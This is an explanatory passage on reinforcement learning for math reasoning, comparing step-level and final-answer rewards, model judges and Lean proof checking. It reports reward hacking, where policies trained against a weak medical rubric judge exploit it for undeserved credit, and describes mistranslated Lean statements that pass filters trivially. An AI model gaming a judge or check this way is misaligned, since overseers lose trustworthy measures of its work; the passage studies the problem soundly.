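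Checking steps can make solutions less coherent even when it improves accuracy. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. Rewarding steps that matched a reference solution gave 63.7% accuracy, while rewarding the final answer gave 53.8%. But the step-rewarded solutions were longer, and in a sample of 45 questions only 22% of them were logically valid, compared with 40% of the answer-rewarded ones. This contradicts the abstract's claim about validity. A reward weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the final answer gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% validity, so keeping the answer check may help, though the sample is small.

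A stronger judge delays the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the source of the weak medical judge described earlier, which gave more and more undeserved credit during training. The policy trained with that judge peaked on the separate HealthBench test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the policy was still improving at the end of training. Larger policies exploited the weak judge in the same way.

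Fine-tuning on a filtered set gives the policy fewer chances to find such weaknesses in the judge than reinforcement learning does, but expert iteration repeats the selection every round. Having people or a judge from another model family review a sample from each round would show whether the original judge's approval still indicates sound reasoning.

### What formal proof leaves unsolved

A proof assistant removes almost all flawed reasoning from the kept samples, and it doesn't reject valid proofs for being long or unusual. But translating a problem into Lean can still change it.

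The earlier example with *a* + *b* = 5 and *ab* = 7 shows how easily this happens. The correct translation uses complex numbers, but a translator might declare *a* and *b* to be real. No real numbers satisfy both equations, because (*a* − *b*)² would equal 25 − 28 = −3. Lean accepts a proof of any conclusion from contradictory assumptions, including that the sum of the squares is 18.

Statements that become trivial in this way pass the filter far more often than the hard problems they replace. Suppose five of the 100 hard problems have trivial translations, which the prover solves 90% of the time, while the other 95 keep their 1% success rate. Eight attempts at each produce 36 proofs of the trivial statements and about eight of the real problems, so 83% of the proofs in the hard band are worthless. Keeping one proof per statement reduces that share to about 41%.

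*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) offers a compromise between a judge and a proof assistant. It has a model rewrite an ordinary proof as separate modules and check each one. This avoids translation into Lean, but the verdict still depends on a model's judgement.

Formal proof also doesn't correct the skew in difficulty, because easy theorems still produce more proofs than hard ones. Lean checked every proof BFS-Prover-V2 trained on, but Xin and colleagues still needed the step filter and the resets to keep the model improving.
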